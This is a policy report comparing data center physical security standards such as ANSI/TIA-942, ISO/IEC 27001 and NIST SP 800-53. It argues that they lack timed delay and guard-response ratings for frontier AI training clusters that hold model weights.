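# Data center physical security standards and the absence of timed delay ratings

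## Two ways to rate a building against intruders

A data center is a building, or group of buildings, that houses computers and the power, cooling and network equipment they need. Banks, hospitals, governments and web companies run their services from data centers, and many rent the space from a specialist. Tenants seldom have the time or skill to inspect the whole building, so the industry relies on standards for what a data center should have and on outside firms that check buildings against them. One part of these standards covers physical security, meaning the fences, doors, locks, cameras and guards that keep out unauthorized people.

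A standard can grade a building's physical security against a list of equipment and procedures, with higher grades requiring a longer or stricter list. It can also grade the building by how many minutes it would delay a particular kind of attacker and whether guards would arrive within that time. Data center standards mostly use lists, while engineers who protect nuclear sites also consider delay and response times.

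### What a training cluster holds

The research group Epoch AI, which tracks large sites through satellite images and permits, defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings that have a common owner or operator and contain chips specialized for AI. Some of these sites mainly process users' requests. A frontier training cluster is the set of linked AI chips that a developer uses to train its most capable models, together with the building that houses them. In late November 2026, the largest site in Epoch AI's database was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Its computers draw 1,246 megawatts, roughly what a mid-sized city uses, and have the computing power of almost 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

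An ordinary data center holds its customers' data, and an attacker who damages the building interrupts their services. A training cluster also holds model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also notes that the files run to terabytes. Nobody could memorize them, as an engineer could memorize an idea, and they are harder to move unnoticed than a small file.

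The finished weights are only one target. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) adds proprietary algorithms, training data and checkpoints. Checkpoints are copies of a partly trained model that a developer saves so that a long training run can resume after a fault, and stealing one gives a thief a portable copy of the model at that stage. An attacker might also want to corrupt the training run or wreck the machines rather than steal anything.

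The machines themselves have resale value. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, relays NBC's reporting that thefts of AI data center equipment in transit have cost over $100 million since June 2026. Thieves took $13 million worth from one trailer bound for a campus in Fayetteville, Georgia. These losses are good evidence of the equipment's value, but they don't show how well any data center resists intruders, because the thefts happened on the road.

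Break-ins at data centers look rare. The trade magazine Mission Critical cites five reported cases of sabotage or equipment theft between 2006 and 2016, though that count covers only what became public and ends before frontier training clusters reached today's size. Industry opinion has since shifted. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, 61 percent of respondents ranked human threats as the top risk, ahead of ransomware. The survey measures worry rather than incidents, and it counts dishonest staff together with outsiders. Drones also hit Amazon Web Services sites in the Middle East in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), but drones require other defenses than the ones rated here, which are meant to stop people from getting in.

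### Who certifies the buildings

The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) publishes ANSI/TIA-942, which grades data centers from Rated-1 to Rated-4. It licenses other firms to audit buildings against the standard. A certificate for a finished facility lasts three years, with a lighter audit in each year between. TIA (2026) counts over 1,000 certifications in more than 800 data centers across more than 60 countries. Another family of standards, EN 50600 in Europe and ISO/IEC 22237 internationally, assigns protection classes to the spaces inside a data center. TÜV NORD's *ISO/IEC 22237 Data Center Standard*, a guide from a German certification company, presents the European standard as an attempt to give the industry the universal approach to physical security it had lacked.

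Customers often ask for other documents too. The accounting firm BDO mentions SOC 2 reports, which follow rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Both cover how an organization handles information as a whole, and the building is one of many items they include.

Grunewald and Brass Gershovich found no security standard written specifically for AI data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed the most common standards, chiefly those for information security, and concluded that they were not designed for AI training. Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026 that data center owners largely choose their own physical protection.

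### Detection, delay and response

Security engineers picture a break-in as two parallel timelines. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, shows both. On the first, the intruder crosses the grounds, gets past the barriers, reaches the target, and steals or damages it. On the second, which belongs to the defender, a sensor gives an alarm, somebody checks that the alarm is real, and the responders get the message and travel to the spot.

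The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the same three functions in its handbook on protecting nuclear sites. Detection begins when a sensor or guard picks up something suspicious and ends only when someone judges it to be a real intrusion. Delay slows the intruder. Response interrupts the intruder and prevents the act. The IAEA assumes that any barrier will eventually give way, so the purpose of a barrier is to provide time for the response.

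Some invented figures show how the parts depend on one another. Suppose an intruder needs two minutes at the fence, one minute to cross the yard, five minutes at a locked door and three minutes inside, for a total of eleven minutes. The guards need seven minutes from the alarm to reach the room, including the time an operator spends checking a camera.

| Where the first alarm comes | Time the intruder still needs | When the guards arrive |
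|---|---|---|
| At the fence, as the intruder starts on it | 11 minutes | 4 minutes before the end |
| At the door, as the intruder starts on it | 8 minutes | 1 minute before the end |
| Inside, once the door is open | 3 minutes | 4 minutes too late |

The door is equally strong in all three cases. If the only alarm is inside, the door's five minutes of delay don't help, because nobody knows about the intruder during that time, so delay before detection does not count. NNSA's *M5-C* (2025), course material from the US agency responsible for nuclear security, states this principle as "Delay after detection".

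In the example, the critical detection point is the start of the attack on the door, the last point on the intruder's path at which an alarm still leaves the guards enough time. If the only alarm is behind the door and the guards arrive four minutes late, a sensor on the existing door would fix the problem. A stronger door would not, even if it held for an hour, because the alarm would still go off only after the intruder had got through.

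*MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, an older US military design handbook, offers a rule of thumb that the total delay, counted from the first detection, should equal the guards' response time. This leaves no margin. Aragon asks for a response time shorter than the time the intruder still needs, which makes sense because sensors miss people and guards get held up. For the same reason, analysts usually work with a probability of interruption, which Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* defines as the chance that the response force arrives before the intruders finish.

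### One door, three requirements

A standard might require the locked door in the example to have a card reader. This is a feature requirement. It is met as long as the feature is present, whatever the feature achieves, so a flimsy door with a card reader passes.

A standard might instead require that the door admit one person at a time. This is a performance requirement because it specifies a result but not how to achieve it. A turnstile, a pair of interlocked doors or an attentive guard could satisfy it. An auditor has to check it by watching people use the entrance or by trying to follow a colleague through.

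A standard might instead require that a door hold off a defined attacker for five minutes. This performance requirement is a delay rating. The number of minutes means little unless the standard also specifies who is attacking and with what tools.

Manufacturers already sell doors with timed delay ratings. BRE Global's *LPS 1175* (2020) is a publicly available British standard for testing doors, walls, fences and similar products. In Issue 8.1 (November 2020), each rating combines a letter with a number. The letter, from A to H, stands for a set of tools and the number of attackers, which is one for A to E and two for F to H. The number, from 1 to 20, is the minimum delay in minutes. A door rated C5 has held out for at least five minutes against one person with tool set C, which BRE Global loosely associates with commercial risks.

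Under Issue 8.1, the clock runs only while the testers are working on the door, not while they rest or change tools, so a real attempt with the same tools could well take longer. But the tests exclude vehicles and explosives, and they assume that the surrounding wall is at least as strong as the door. They also apply to a locked door, and BRE Global credits a door that is only latched with no resistance. A C5 certificate therefore supports a claim about one product under stated conditions, not about the whole building.

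Continental Europe has a similar scheme in EN 1627, with six resistance classes for doors, windows and façades. Accredited laboratories attack each product with a defined set of tools for a specified time, according to the manufacturer Arbonia. *Burglar Resistance with Resistance Class RC 2 and RC 3*, from the manufacturer TORMAX, lists three minutes for class RC2 and five for RC3.

### What an auditor can check by looking

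Feature requirements are easy to audit, which largely explains why the industry likes them. The IAEA calls them prescriptive requirements and gives the example of a 2.4-meter chain-link fence around a site. An inspector can look at the fence, measure it and read the maintenance records, and a second inspector should reach the same answer. The method also works for very long lists. When a data center in Houston earned a Rated-3 certificate under the B edition of ANSI/TIA-942, its director of operations said the certification covered over 2,600 items, including security (Mission Critical, *Netrality Properties’ Houston Data Center Receives ANSI/TIA-942-B Certification Rating 3*).

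A list of requirements doesn't measure protection in a unit that can be compared with a guard force's seven-minute response time. In its public summary of the four levels, TIA describes protection against physical events as "limited" at Rated-1 and "improved" at Rated-2. Rated-3 sites are protected against most physical events, and Rated-4 sites against almost all.

A timed rating allows that comparison, but someone has to attack sample doors in a laboratory and measure how long the guards take to respond. The IAEA suggests separate exercises for separate shifts, since the night crew may be slower than the day crew. Full mock attacks are the most realistic test of a whole site, but the agency describes them as demanding and costly. Designers cannot test a building that has not been built, so they must rely on a computer model, which is no more accurate than the delays and detection rates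 entered into it.

The two methods differ less for a single door than for a whole site. Once a laboratory has tested and certified a door, a data center auditor only needs to read the certificate, and the IAEA lists such certificates among the things an inspector can check. A data center standard could therefore require a door rated to resist intruders for five minutes without asking its auditors to time anything. Rating a whole site in minutes takes much more work, because the result also depends on the alarms, the guards and every route to the target, and these differ from one site to the next.

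### The question and the competing answers

The owner of a building that houses a frontier training cluster could be required to state how long the building would delay intruders and to show that responders would arrive within that time. Data center standards generally lack timed ratings, but some European and government rules do contain times. The European burglary classes give the number of minutes a door should resist attack, but they don't cover the guards' response. The US rule on storing classified information, in the July 2026 version reproduced in eCFR's *§ 2001.43 Storage*, sets alarm response times of five to 30 minutes, depending on the secrecy of the material and the other protection around it. STIG Viewer's *Information Security (INFOSEC)* (2026) shows the 30-minute figure in a US defense checklist for rooms that hold equipment for a secret network, with regular inspection as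 the alternative.

Supporters of rated levels, as in ANSI/TIA-942, prefer a grade that a licensed auditor can confirm anywhere in the world. ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and the US government's catalog of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, are based on the view that an organization should choose its protection according to its own risks. Supporters of protection classes, as in EN 50600, argue that one grade for the whole site is too coarse because the rooms inside a data center need different degrees of protection. Nuclear security engineers would judge the site by the chance that responders interrupt an intruder on its weakest path. A draft standard for SL5, the highest of five security levels that the research organization RAND has defined for AI developers, relies on fixed deadlines for the response. Skeptics reply that delaying an intruder at a door for a few minutes matters little if a thief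 can copy the model weights over a network or an employee can take them. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) already advises data center owners to concentrate on detection over delay when they expect a covert attack. A practical objection is that a timed rating depends on someone being able to measure the delay at a working training site and certify the result.

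## The case for rated levels: ANSI/TIA-942

A committee of cabling engineers wrote ANSI/TIA-942. When they started, companies were building large halls for web servers without any general standard for planning them. *TIA data-center standard nearing completion*, an August 2004 report in the trade magazine Cabling Installation & Maintenance, describes data centers as often an afterthought in the building process. In *Telecommunications Infrastructure Standard for Data Centers*, the committee's co-chairs, Jew and DiMinico (2003), wanted designers to start planning for the computers earlier and wanted one official grading scheme to replace several proprietary ones. The title mentions only telecommunications, but close to half of the technical content concerns the building, including its power, air conditioning and security.

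TIA drew on the Uptime Institute for its grades. The Institute, a consortium, had already sorted data centers into four tiers by how well they keep running when equipment fails or needs maintenance. The first edition of the standard (TIA, 2005) put the tiers in an annex of recommendations. TIA now calls the grades Rated-1 to Rated-4.

### What each level means

The levels mainly describe spare capacity. Suppose a hall needs four cooling units. A Rated-1 building has exactly four, with a single path of pipes and cables to the computers, so one failed unit leaves the hall short of cooling. A Rated-2 building has a spare unit but still only one path, and work on that path requires a shutdown. A Rated-3 building has more than one path, and technicians can take any piece of equipment out of service while the computers run. A Rated-4 building has several paths in use at once and can lose any one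 component without an interruption.

ADC Krone's *TIA-942 Data Centre Standards Overview* (2008), a cabling manufacturer's guide to the 2005 edition, gives an availability figure for each tier. Tier 1 availability is 99.671 percent, which allows 28.8 hours of downtime a year. The table lists these figures beside the security wording from a later TIA overview.

| Level | Power and cooling | Downtime per year, 2005 edition | Security, in TIA's overview |
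|---|---|---|---|
| Rated-1 | One path, no spares | 28.8 hours | "limited protection against physical events" |
| Rated-2 | One path, spare components | 22.0 hours | Not mentioned |
| Rated-3 | Several paths, maintenance without a shutdown | 1.6 hours | "improved physical security" |
| Rated-4 | Several active paths, survives a single failure | 0.4 hours | "the highest level of security" |

The power and cooling grades contain performance requirements. Henry Franc, vice-chair of the TIA committee responsible for the standard, explains on cable maker Belden's website that a Rated-4 design allows for one fault without downtime. An auditor can pick a component, ask the staff to switch it off and see whether the computers stay on.

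TIA's public descriptions of the rated levels use only adjectives to describe security. They define a fault without defining an intruder, so a customer cannot tell from them what kind of attack a Rated-4 building should withstand, or for how long.

### From advice to requirement

Buyers started using the tiers at once. In a September mailing-list post, *TIA-942 Datacenter Standardization*, Jain (2005) replied to an operator whose prospective buyers had already asked, in several requests for bids, how its sites fit the new standard. The operator thought the standard left out many things that were far more likely to cause an outage than the cables. Jain objected that a building could have Tier 4 telecommunications and be Tier 1 in other respects, and that the standard mentioned staffing, testing and procedures without really discussing them.

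The annex was then informative, meaning that it gave advice. Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Revised TIA-942 Data Center Standard Approved for Publication* explains that a normative annex contains requirements. Some people still used the advice to "certify" buildings to a tier. Siemon, a cabling manufacturer, calls this a mistake in *TIA releases 942-A*, a guide to the next edition, and says it led TIA to remove or reword much of the Uptime material.

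TIA later changed course and announced its own certification program in 2019. Licensed auditors were then grading buildings against an annex that was still officially advisory, and Franc says the annex became mandatory because of the program.

That happened in Revision C, which TIA (2024) announced on 9 May 2024. Under the changes listed in *TIA-942 Revision C of Data Center Infrastructure Standard* by Accuris, which sells the text, the rating tables are binding on anyone who uses TIA's ratings, but an owner may use any other data center rating system instead. So an owner can follow ANSI/TIA-942-C and grade the building on a different scale. Accuris' wording does not rule out a scale based on minutes of delay, although a building graded that way would not have one of TIA's four ratings.

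Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *TIA-942-C Data Center Standard Brings a Host of Changes and Updates* (2024) summarizes a webinar in which Jonathan Jew, who edited Revision C, described the new tables. Entries that used to read "Yes" or "No" now read "Required" or "Not Required". The committee also clarified the rows on security access control and monitoring. Another contributor, David Kozischek of Corning, said the new wording would help owners pass an audit.

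The tables now also allow for "lights-out" data centers, which normally run without staff on site. When an alarm goes off in such a building, responders have to travel there, so response time matters more than in a building with its own guards. The webinar summary does not mention a required response time.

The committee also made risk analysis and mitigation a required part of choosing a site. Jacques Fluet, who directs TIA's data center program, explained that small data centers close to their users cannot always avoid roads and airports. Designers who once had to build away from such hazards can now analyze the risk and reduce it. For site selection alone, TIA has moved away from a checklist and closer to standards that let owners choose protection based on risk.

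### The security rows

Anyone can buy ANSI/TIA-942, but TIA does not post the tables for free. One retailer charges €521 before tax for the 166-page Revision B, published in July 2017 (TIA, 2017). Public knowledge of the individual rows therefore comes mostly from summaries. The most useful one for security is an old article for electrical contractors, *Data Center Design Recommendations* (Michelson, 2004), which lists selected recommendations from the draft of the first edition, tier by tier. Each tier was supposed to include everything in the tier below.

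An unofficial copy of the Rated-4 column from an older edition is also available on a document-sharing site. It indicates which other subjects the tables cover, but it is not evidence of what TIA requires now.

| Subject | What the row states | Kind of requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior walls | One hour of fire resistance, preferably two, from Tier 1 | Time, against fire | Michelson, 2004 draft |
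| Security doors | Solid wood, metal frames, full height, from Tier 2 | Feature | Michelson, 2004 draft |
| Computer room entrances | Mantraps, from Tier 3 | Feature with a stated purpose | Michelson, 2004 draft |
| Cables from outside carriers | Routes at least 66 feet apart, from Tier 3 | Dimension | Michelson, 2004 draft |
| Generators | A secured area in a separate building or enclosure, at Tier 4 | Feature | Michelson, 2004 draft |
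| Vehicles | Separation from the building | Dimension | Unofficial copy |
| Access control | Controls on entry, room by room | Feature | Unofficial copy |
| Cameras | Camera coverage | Feature | Unofficial copy |
| Bullet resistance | A grade of resistance to gunfire | Performance, without a time | Unofficial copy |
| Security rooms | A guarded room for security staff and equipment | Feature | Unofficial copy |
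| Emergency exits | Delayed egress | Time, for people leaving | Unofficial copy |

None of Michelson's Tier 1 examples is aimed at intruders. Protection against them starts at Tier 2, which requires doors of a certain material but doesn't specify how long they must resist attack. By comparison, Security Magazine describes forced-entry doors rated for 15 or 60 minutes. The 60-minute door must withstand six attackers using a specified set of hand tools.

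At Tier 3 the draft adds mantraps, small spaces with two doors that let one person through at a time. Michelson says they are meant to prevent one credential from admitting more than one person, which comes close to a performance requirement. Mantraps control access by making it hard to slip in unnoticed, but the recommendation does not specify how long their doors should resist forced entry.

Bullet resistance is the row most like a delay rating. Laboratories test glass and doors against defined kinds of gunfire, and Security Magazine mentions eight levels in UL 752, a widely used American standard for these tests. A forced-entry rating would work the same way but would also include a number of minutes.

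The phrase "delayed egress" can mislead a reader looking for delay times, because egress means leaving. A delayed-egress lock keeps an emergency exit closed for a short time after someone inside pushes on it, and usually sounds an alarm. This might help guards by slowing a thief on the way out with a server, but the length of the delay doesn't show how long the door would resist someone trying to get in.

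None of these accounts includes a forced-entry time or a response time for guards. Michelson expects Tier 3 sites to have staff around the clock, but for maintenance and repair. The omission is fairly good evidence that the older editions contain no such times, although her article covers only a small part of the draft. It is weaker evidence for Revision C, because the public summaries report that the committee clarified access control and monitoring but do not give the new wording. Reading the rating tables in Revision C would settle the point.

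The one-hour wall shows that the committee did not object to timed ratings in principle. A fire rating works much like a door's delay rating. A laboratory exposes a sample wall to a defined fire and records how long it holds, and designers then specify walls by the hour. The wall gives sprinklers and firefighters time to act. Revision C still includes fire resistance in its tables, but now sets the same requirement for all walls, ceilings and roofs.

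The comparison with fire is limited because an intruder may choose tools and look for the weakest wall, so a tested time for one wall is weaker evidence about the whole building than it is for fire. That is a reason not to rely on a single door or wall, but it doesn't explain why the tables should give an hour for fire and only a material for the security doors.

### Why a checklist suits an availability standard

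The design makes sense for its purpose. Customers of an ordinary data center lose money whenever the computers stop, and most causes of outages have nothing to do with intruders. In *Telecommunications Infrastructure Standard for Data Centers*, a later set of slides with the same title as the 2003 presentation, DiMinico notes that human error and operating procedures have a major impact on availability. Known break-ins are rare. An availability standard that focused mainly on burglars would serve these customers badly.

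Auditors can also apply a checklist the same way in any country. A guard force's response time depends on the staffing contract, the site layout and perhaps the local police, and it can change soon after an audit. Designers are supposed to use ANSI/TIA-942 before the building exists, and perhaps before the owner has hired any guards, so they can draw a mantrap on a floor plan but can't yet time a response.

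This is a strong argument against putting a fixed response time in the tables, but a much weaker one against a delay rating for doors, because an auditor can check that rating from a certificate and a designer can specify it years before the building opens.

Rated levels also help customers compare sites. Without a common scale, a customer would have trouble telling whether two operators who both promise high reliability are offering the same thing. Jew and DiMinico promised an objective way to compare centers, and the 2005 requests for bids show that customers wanted one. In the 2024 webinar, Jew said that TIA's is one of only a few rating systems that financial institutions accept for their facilities. The ratings also help buyers decide what to pay for. In the ADC Krone guide, a Tier 3 building costs twice as much per square foot as a Tier 1 building.

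The large number of certifications is good evidence that owners and customers find the scheme useful, but not that certified buildings resist intruders, since nobody has published break-in rates by rated level. Such figures would be hard to interpret, because owners of highly rated buildings probably hold more valuable equipment and data and so may attract more determined thieves.

### One grade for the whole building

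According to DiMinico's slides, an owner can grade the architecture, security, mechanical, electrical and telecommunications systems separately, and the overall grade equals the lowest of them. This rule makes it harder for a building to earn a high grade mainly through its generators and cooling, which is a common complaint from critics of rated levels.

A hypothetical building with level 4 electrical, mechanical and telecommunications systems, level 3 architecture and level 2 security would have an overall grade of 2, because the lowest level sets the grade. Raising security to level 4 would lift the overall grade only to 3, because the architecture would then be the weakest part. DiMinico was describing the first edition, and TIA's recent summaries do not repeat this rule. If auditors still apply it, a building's overall grade cannot exceed its security level.

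The overall rating still gives a customer little information about security, because a building with a Rated-3 certificate could have level 3 or level 4 security.

The single grade is even less useful for a frontier training cluster. Developers save checkpoints during training, so after a power failure they lose only the work since the last checkpoint and the time needed to restart, but they cannot take back stolen model weights. A developer could sensibly spend less on spare generators and more on security, and end up with level 2 power and level 4 security. Under the lowest-grade rule, this building is Rated-2 overall, the same as a building that reaches level 2 in everything. Michelson pointed out that different systems in one building may need different tiers. Her example was a site with an unreliable electricity supply, which might need a Tier 3 electrical system but only a Tier 2 mechanical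 one. Publishing the security grade separately would solve this part of the problem without changing the tables.

It would not solve the deeper problem, which is that the levels were built around availability. Franc's definition of Rated-4 refers to protection against nearly all physical events "to maintain availability". A thief who copies the weights and leaves quietly causes no downtime, so the theft would not count as a failure by that measure.

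Franc, though he is the committee's vice-chair, has his own doubts about how people use the ratings. He writes that TIA measures availability with a predefined checklist, and that many professionals prefer guidance they can adapt to their circumstances. Uptime matters more in a hospital than in a shop, and a site amid heavy city construction has more reason than a remote one to bring its cables in by several routes. He recommends the tables as a starting point and warns owners against treating the certificate as the goal. But if every owner adjusts the list, customers can no longer compare two buildings by their grades.

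Jain's complaint about staffing and procedures is the more serious one for physical security. An owner can install every required device and still have a night shift that takes 20 minutes to reach the computer room, and an auditor who checks only that the equipment is there won't notice the delay.

### Uptime tiers, BICSI 002 and TIA-5017

Related standards do not supply the missing delay ratings. The Uptime Institute's tiers are about redundancy, and it sells physical security advice as a separate service, described in Uptime Institute's *Facility Security Review*. Uptime Institute's *Managing data center access* (2019) found no "one size fits all" solution to physical security. Spending was commonly around 5 percent of the operations budget but reached 30 percent in extreme cases. BICSI 002 is a best-practice guide to data center design from an association of cabling professionals. Jew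 co-chaired that project too, and DiMinico's slides present it as a complement to ANSI/TIA-942. TIA-5017 covers the physical security of telecommunications infrastructure, such as cabling, on a customer's premises. According to the scope that GlobalSpec reproduces, it aims to prevent theft, vandalism and intrusion, and it sets minimum functional performance for the security elements. It is therefore the closest of the three to a performance standard, but the scope contains no delay or response times and covers telecommunications infrastructure rather than the whole building.

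### The AI addendum

In March 2026, TIA announced that it had started work on an artificial intelligence addendum to Revision C, with publication planned for mid-2027. The announced scope includes high-speed cabling, electrical systems and cooling, including liquid cooling, but not physical security.

These priorities reflect what designers of AI sites have been struggling with. Designers have to get power, cooling and data to the chips before there is a working cluster to protect. In the 2024 webinar, Jew described a plan to connect two AI clusters in separate rooms, which needed about 70,000 to 80,000 optical fibers. Dense racks of AI chips also produce more heat than traditional air cooling was designed to remove.

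The same announcement promoted DCE 9000, a planned quality standard for data center equipment suppliers. Amazon Web Services and Oracle have joined the effort. The standard is meant to prevent defects and inconsistent parts, so it would not add the missing security requirements either.

The committee could still widen the addendum beyond the focus described in the announcement. The committee's subcommittee TR-42.1, which is writing the addendum, already works on physical security. It is also responsible for TIA-5017, and in January 2026 TIA put a revision of that standard to a further ballot and asked for public comments (TIA, 2026). In early December 2026, TIA's page for ANSI/TIA-942 still showed Revision C, with no addendum. TIA has invited data center owners and operators to help write the addendum, which gives AI developers a chance to ask for delay ratings before the text is final.

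## The case for controls chosen by risk: ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and NIST SP 800-53

A TIA committee decides what a Rated-3 building must contain. ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and the US government's NIST SP 800-53 leave much more of the choice of protection to the organization that runs the site. Its managers work out what they could lose and who might want it, then choose controls to match.

### What each document attests

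An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers a management system, meaning the procedures an organization uses to assess its risks, choose security measures and check that they still work. An outside certification body audits those procedures. Annex A of the standard lists controls, which are safeguards ranging from locks to training courses. The organization compares its own choices with this list and records in a statement of applicability which controls it uses and why it leaves others out.

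In a SOC 2 report, a company describes its service and the controls it relies on, and an auditor gives an opinion on whether those controls meet criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Because each company writes its own controls, the auditor tests the entry procedure that company has, even if another company's is much stricter.

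NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which compares it to a toolbox. Federal agencies must use it for their systems, and private companies may. A companion volume, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), defines three baselines, or starting sets of controls, for systems where a breach would cause low, moderate or high harm.

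Cloud companies that sell to federal agencies usually meet the catalogue's requirements through FedRAMP, the government's certification program for cloud services. This year the program replaced its impact levels with classes. FedRAMP (2026) describes Class B as an updated version of Low and Class C as the replacement for Moderate. Class D corresponds to High, and Class A is a new entry level. A developer that trains models only for its own use doesn't need FedRAMP certification, but it can still adopt the catalogue.

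### The physical clauses

NIST's main control on entry, PE-3, requires the owner to check people's authorization before letting them in, keep entry logs, escort visitors and look after keys and combinations. The owner can control entrances with devices such as card readers, with guards, or with both. Open Security Architecture's *PE-03 Physical Access Control*, a free copy of the control with NIST's guidance, notes that guards can be professional security staff, system users or administrative staff. A receptionist can therefore count as a guard, which is reasonable for checking badges, but a "guarded" entrance may not have anyone able to stop an intruder.

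Open Security Architecture also matches PE-3 to five Annex A controls in the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001. These cover security perimeters, physical entry, securing offices and rooms, monitoring the premises, and working in secure areas. The only SOC 2 match is criterion CC6.4, which covers restricting physical access to facilities and protected information to authorized people.

A mapping of this kind shows that two standards cover the same subject, but not that they require equally strong measures. None of the ISO titles mentions a delay or response time. This is only weak evidence about the full text, since a title is unlikely to include a number. But a fixed number of minutes would fit badly in a standard whose users choose the strength of each measure based on their own risk assessment.

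PE-6 requires the owner to monitor physical access in order to detect and respond to incidents. NIST's discussion of alarms, reproduced in *PE-6 Monitoring Physical Access*, comes close to the nuclear engineers' trio of detection, delay and response. Alarms work with barriers and guards, and can alert staff when someone attempts to get in, but they can also trigger a response after someone has breached the other protection. PE-6 allows either, although a door's delay helps the guards only if the alarm goes off before the intruder gets through the door.

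NIST numbers the optional additions to its controls, called enhancements, in parentheses. The table shows which enhancements FedRAMP's 2026 baselines require, according to its *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)* and *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring (CA)*. Both reproduce version 5.2.0 of the catalogue, from May 2026.

| Control | What the owner must do | FedRAMP classes that require it |
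|---|---|---|
| PE-3 | Control entry to the building | B, C, D |
| PE-3(1) | Check authorization again at the spaces that hold the system | D |
| PE-3(3) | Post guards at chosen access points around the clock | None |
| PE-3(7) | Limit access with physical barriers | None |
| PE-3(8) | Install access control vestibules (mantraps) at chosen places | None |
| PE-6 | Monitor entry to the building | B, C, D |
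| PE-6(1) | Use intrusion alarms and surveillance equipment | C, D |
| PE-6(2) | Recognize intrusions automatically and start a response | None |
| PE-6(3) | Film chosen areas and review the recordings | None |
| PE-6(4) | Monitor the spaces that hold the system separately | D |
| CA-8(3) | Have testers try to get past the entrances | None |

For PE-3 and PE-6, NIST makes the same choices in its own 2020 baselines, with Low, Moderate and High in place of B, C and D. So even the High baseline makes round-the-clock guards, mantraps and an explicit requirement for barriers optional, whereas the 2004 draft of ANSI/TIA-942 recommended mantraps from Tier 3. A High site will still have walls and doors, and PE-3 requires the owner to control who comes through them, but the baseline doesn't specify how strong the walls and doors must be.

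CA-8(3) is the closest thing in the catalogue to a mock attack. It specifies announced or unannounced attempts to get past the controls at a building's entrances, as often as the owner decides. Testers could record how long the guards took to arrive, but the control does not require this.

### One blank, filled in two ways

Many of NIST's controls contain blanks, marked "organization-defined", which the organization fills in. In PE-6(2), the enhancement on automatic responses, the organization names the types of intrusion to recognize, the response actions to start and the automated mechanisms to use.

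| Blank in PE-6(2) | Filled in with equipment | Filled in with a time |
|---|---|---|
| Types of intrusion | Forced entry at the computer room door | The start of an attack on the computer room door |
| Response actions | Sound an alarm and switch on a camera | Send guards who reach the door within seven minutes |
| Automated mechanisms | Door sensor and alarm panel | Door sensor and alarm panel |

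The first version is a feature requirement, which an assessor can check by looking at the panel and setting off the alarm, while the second is a performance requirement, which the assessor would have to check by timing a drill. Once the organization has specified a value, NIST treats it as a permanent part of the control, so the seven minutes would bind the owner from then on. But PE-6(2) only requires the owner to "initiate" the response, so a lenient assessor might pass a site where the guards left promptly but arrived late.

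The first blank matters as much as the second because, in the earlier break-in example, a seven-minute response succeeded only if the alarm came before the door was open.

A delay rating for the door itself is harder to fit into SP 800-53. The whole text of PE-3(7) is "Limit access using physical barriers", with no blank where an organization could enter how long the barriers should hold. But NIST lets organizations add detail to a control as long as they don't change its intent or its original language. An owner could therefore use PE-3(7) to specify a door with a five-minute rating under LPS 1175, the British test standard.

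In FedRAMP's copy, other physical controls do have blanks where owners set how long to keep video recordings and visitor records, and how soon to fix problems that a fire inspector finds. None of the family's 51 controls and enhancements has a blank specifically for how long a barrier must hold or how soon guards must arrive. Owners can add those times, but nothing on the form prompts them to.

FedRAMP used to fill in many of the blanks. The reference site myctrl.tools lists FedRAMP's earlier values for PE-3, which required both access devices and guards, escorts for visitors throughout the restricted area, and a yearly inventory of keys and similar devices. None of these requirements specified a delay or response time.

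In June 2026 FedRAMP announced that it would remove most of its assigned values and have providers set their own. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) explains that providers tend to treat a minimum as a ceiling. If something is required every 30 days, they promise it every 30 days, even when their commercial service already does it daily. Almost no providers tried to exceed the assigned values in their security plans.

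Similarly, if a standard required five minutes of delay, most owners would probably buy five-minute doors. That would be a serious problem only if five minutes were too short, and some owners would otherwise have bought weaker doors. FedRAMP's observation comes from long experience of reading security plans, though the notice gives no figures. It also concerns what providers wrote down. In the 30-day example, the actual service was better than the document described, so the harm was partly to the document's accuracy.

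### Why the owner should set the measure

NIST holds that no single set of controls addresses every security concern in every situation. This argument is strong for physical security, because the delay a door must provide depends on how long guards take to arrive. Suppose one site has guards two minutes from the computer room and another relies on police who take 20 minutes. A standard that required every site to have doors that resist attack for five minutes would require more than the first site may need and leave the second badly exposed. Each site's owner is better placed than a committee to work out the right delay.

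A good risk assessment may therefore already include delay. An owner who expects a forced entry would ask when the alarm goes off, how long the doors hold and when help arrives, and could record the answers without any change to the catalogue. NIST has a suitable concept, the capability, which is a set of controls that reinforce one another for a common purpose. It points out that assessors have traditionally passed or failed controls one by one, although a capability may survive the failure of a single control. An owner could define the capability as stopping an intruder before they reach the model weights, and judge the sensor, the door and the guards together, which would be very close to what nuclear engineers do.

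NIST's method also suits a frontier training cluster better than TIA's overall rating in one respect. Under the lowest-grade rule in TIA's first edition, modest backup power lowered the rating of a building with excellent security. NIST instead sets the baseline by the highest potential harm, so a system starts from the High baseline if theft of its information would do high harm, even if an outage would do little. The owner may then relax controls that serve only availability, if a risk assessment supports the change and it doesn't weaken the protection of the information. NIST's list of controls that may be relaxed this way includes emergency power but not PE-3 or PE-6. A developer can therefore spend less on backup power and more on physical security without getting a worse formal assessment.

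NIST forbids owners to drop controls arbitrarily. They must record a reason for each control they remove and get a responsible official to approve it. If a control is impractical, they can substitute another that gives comparable protection, but they must explain how it does so and accept the remaining risk.

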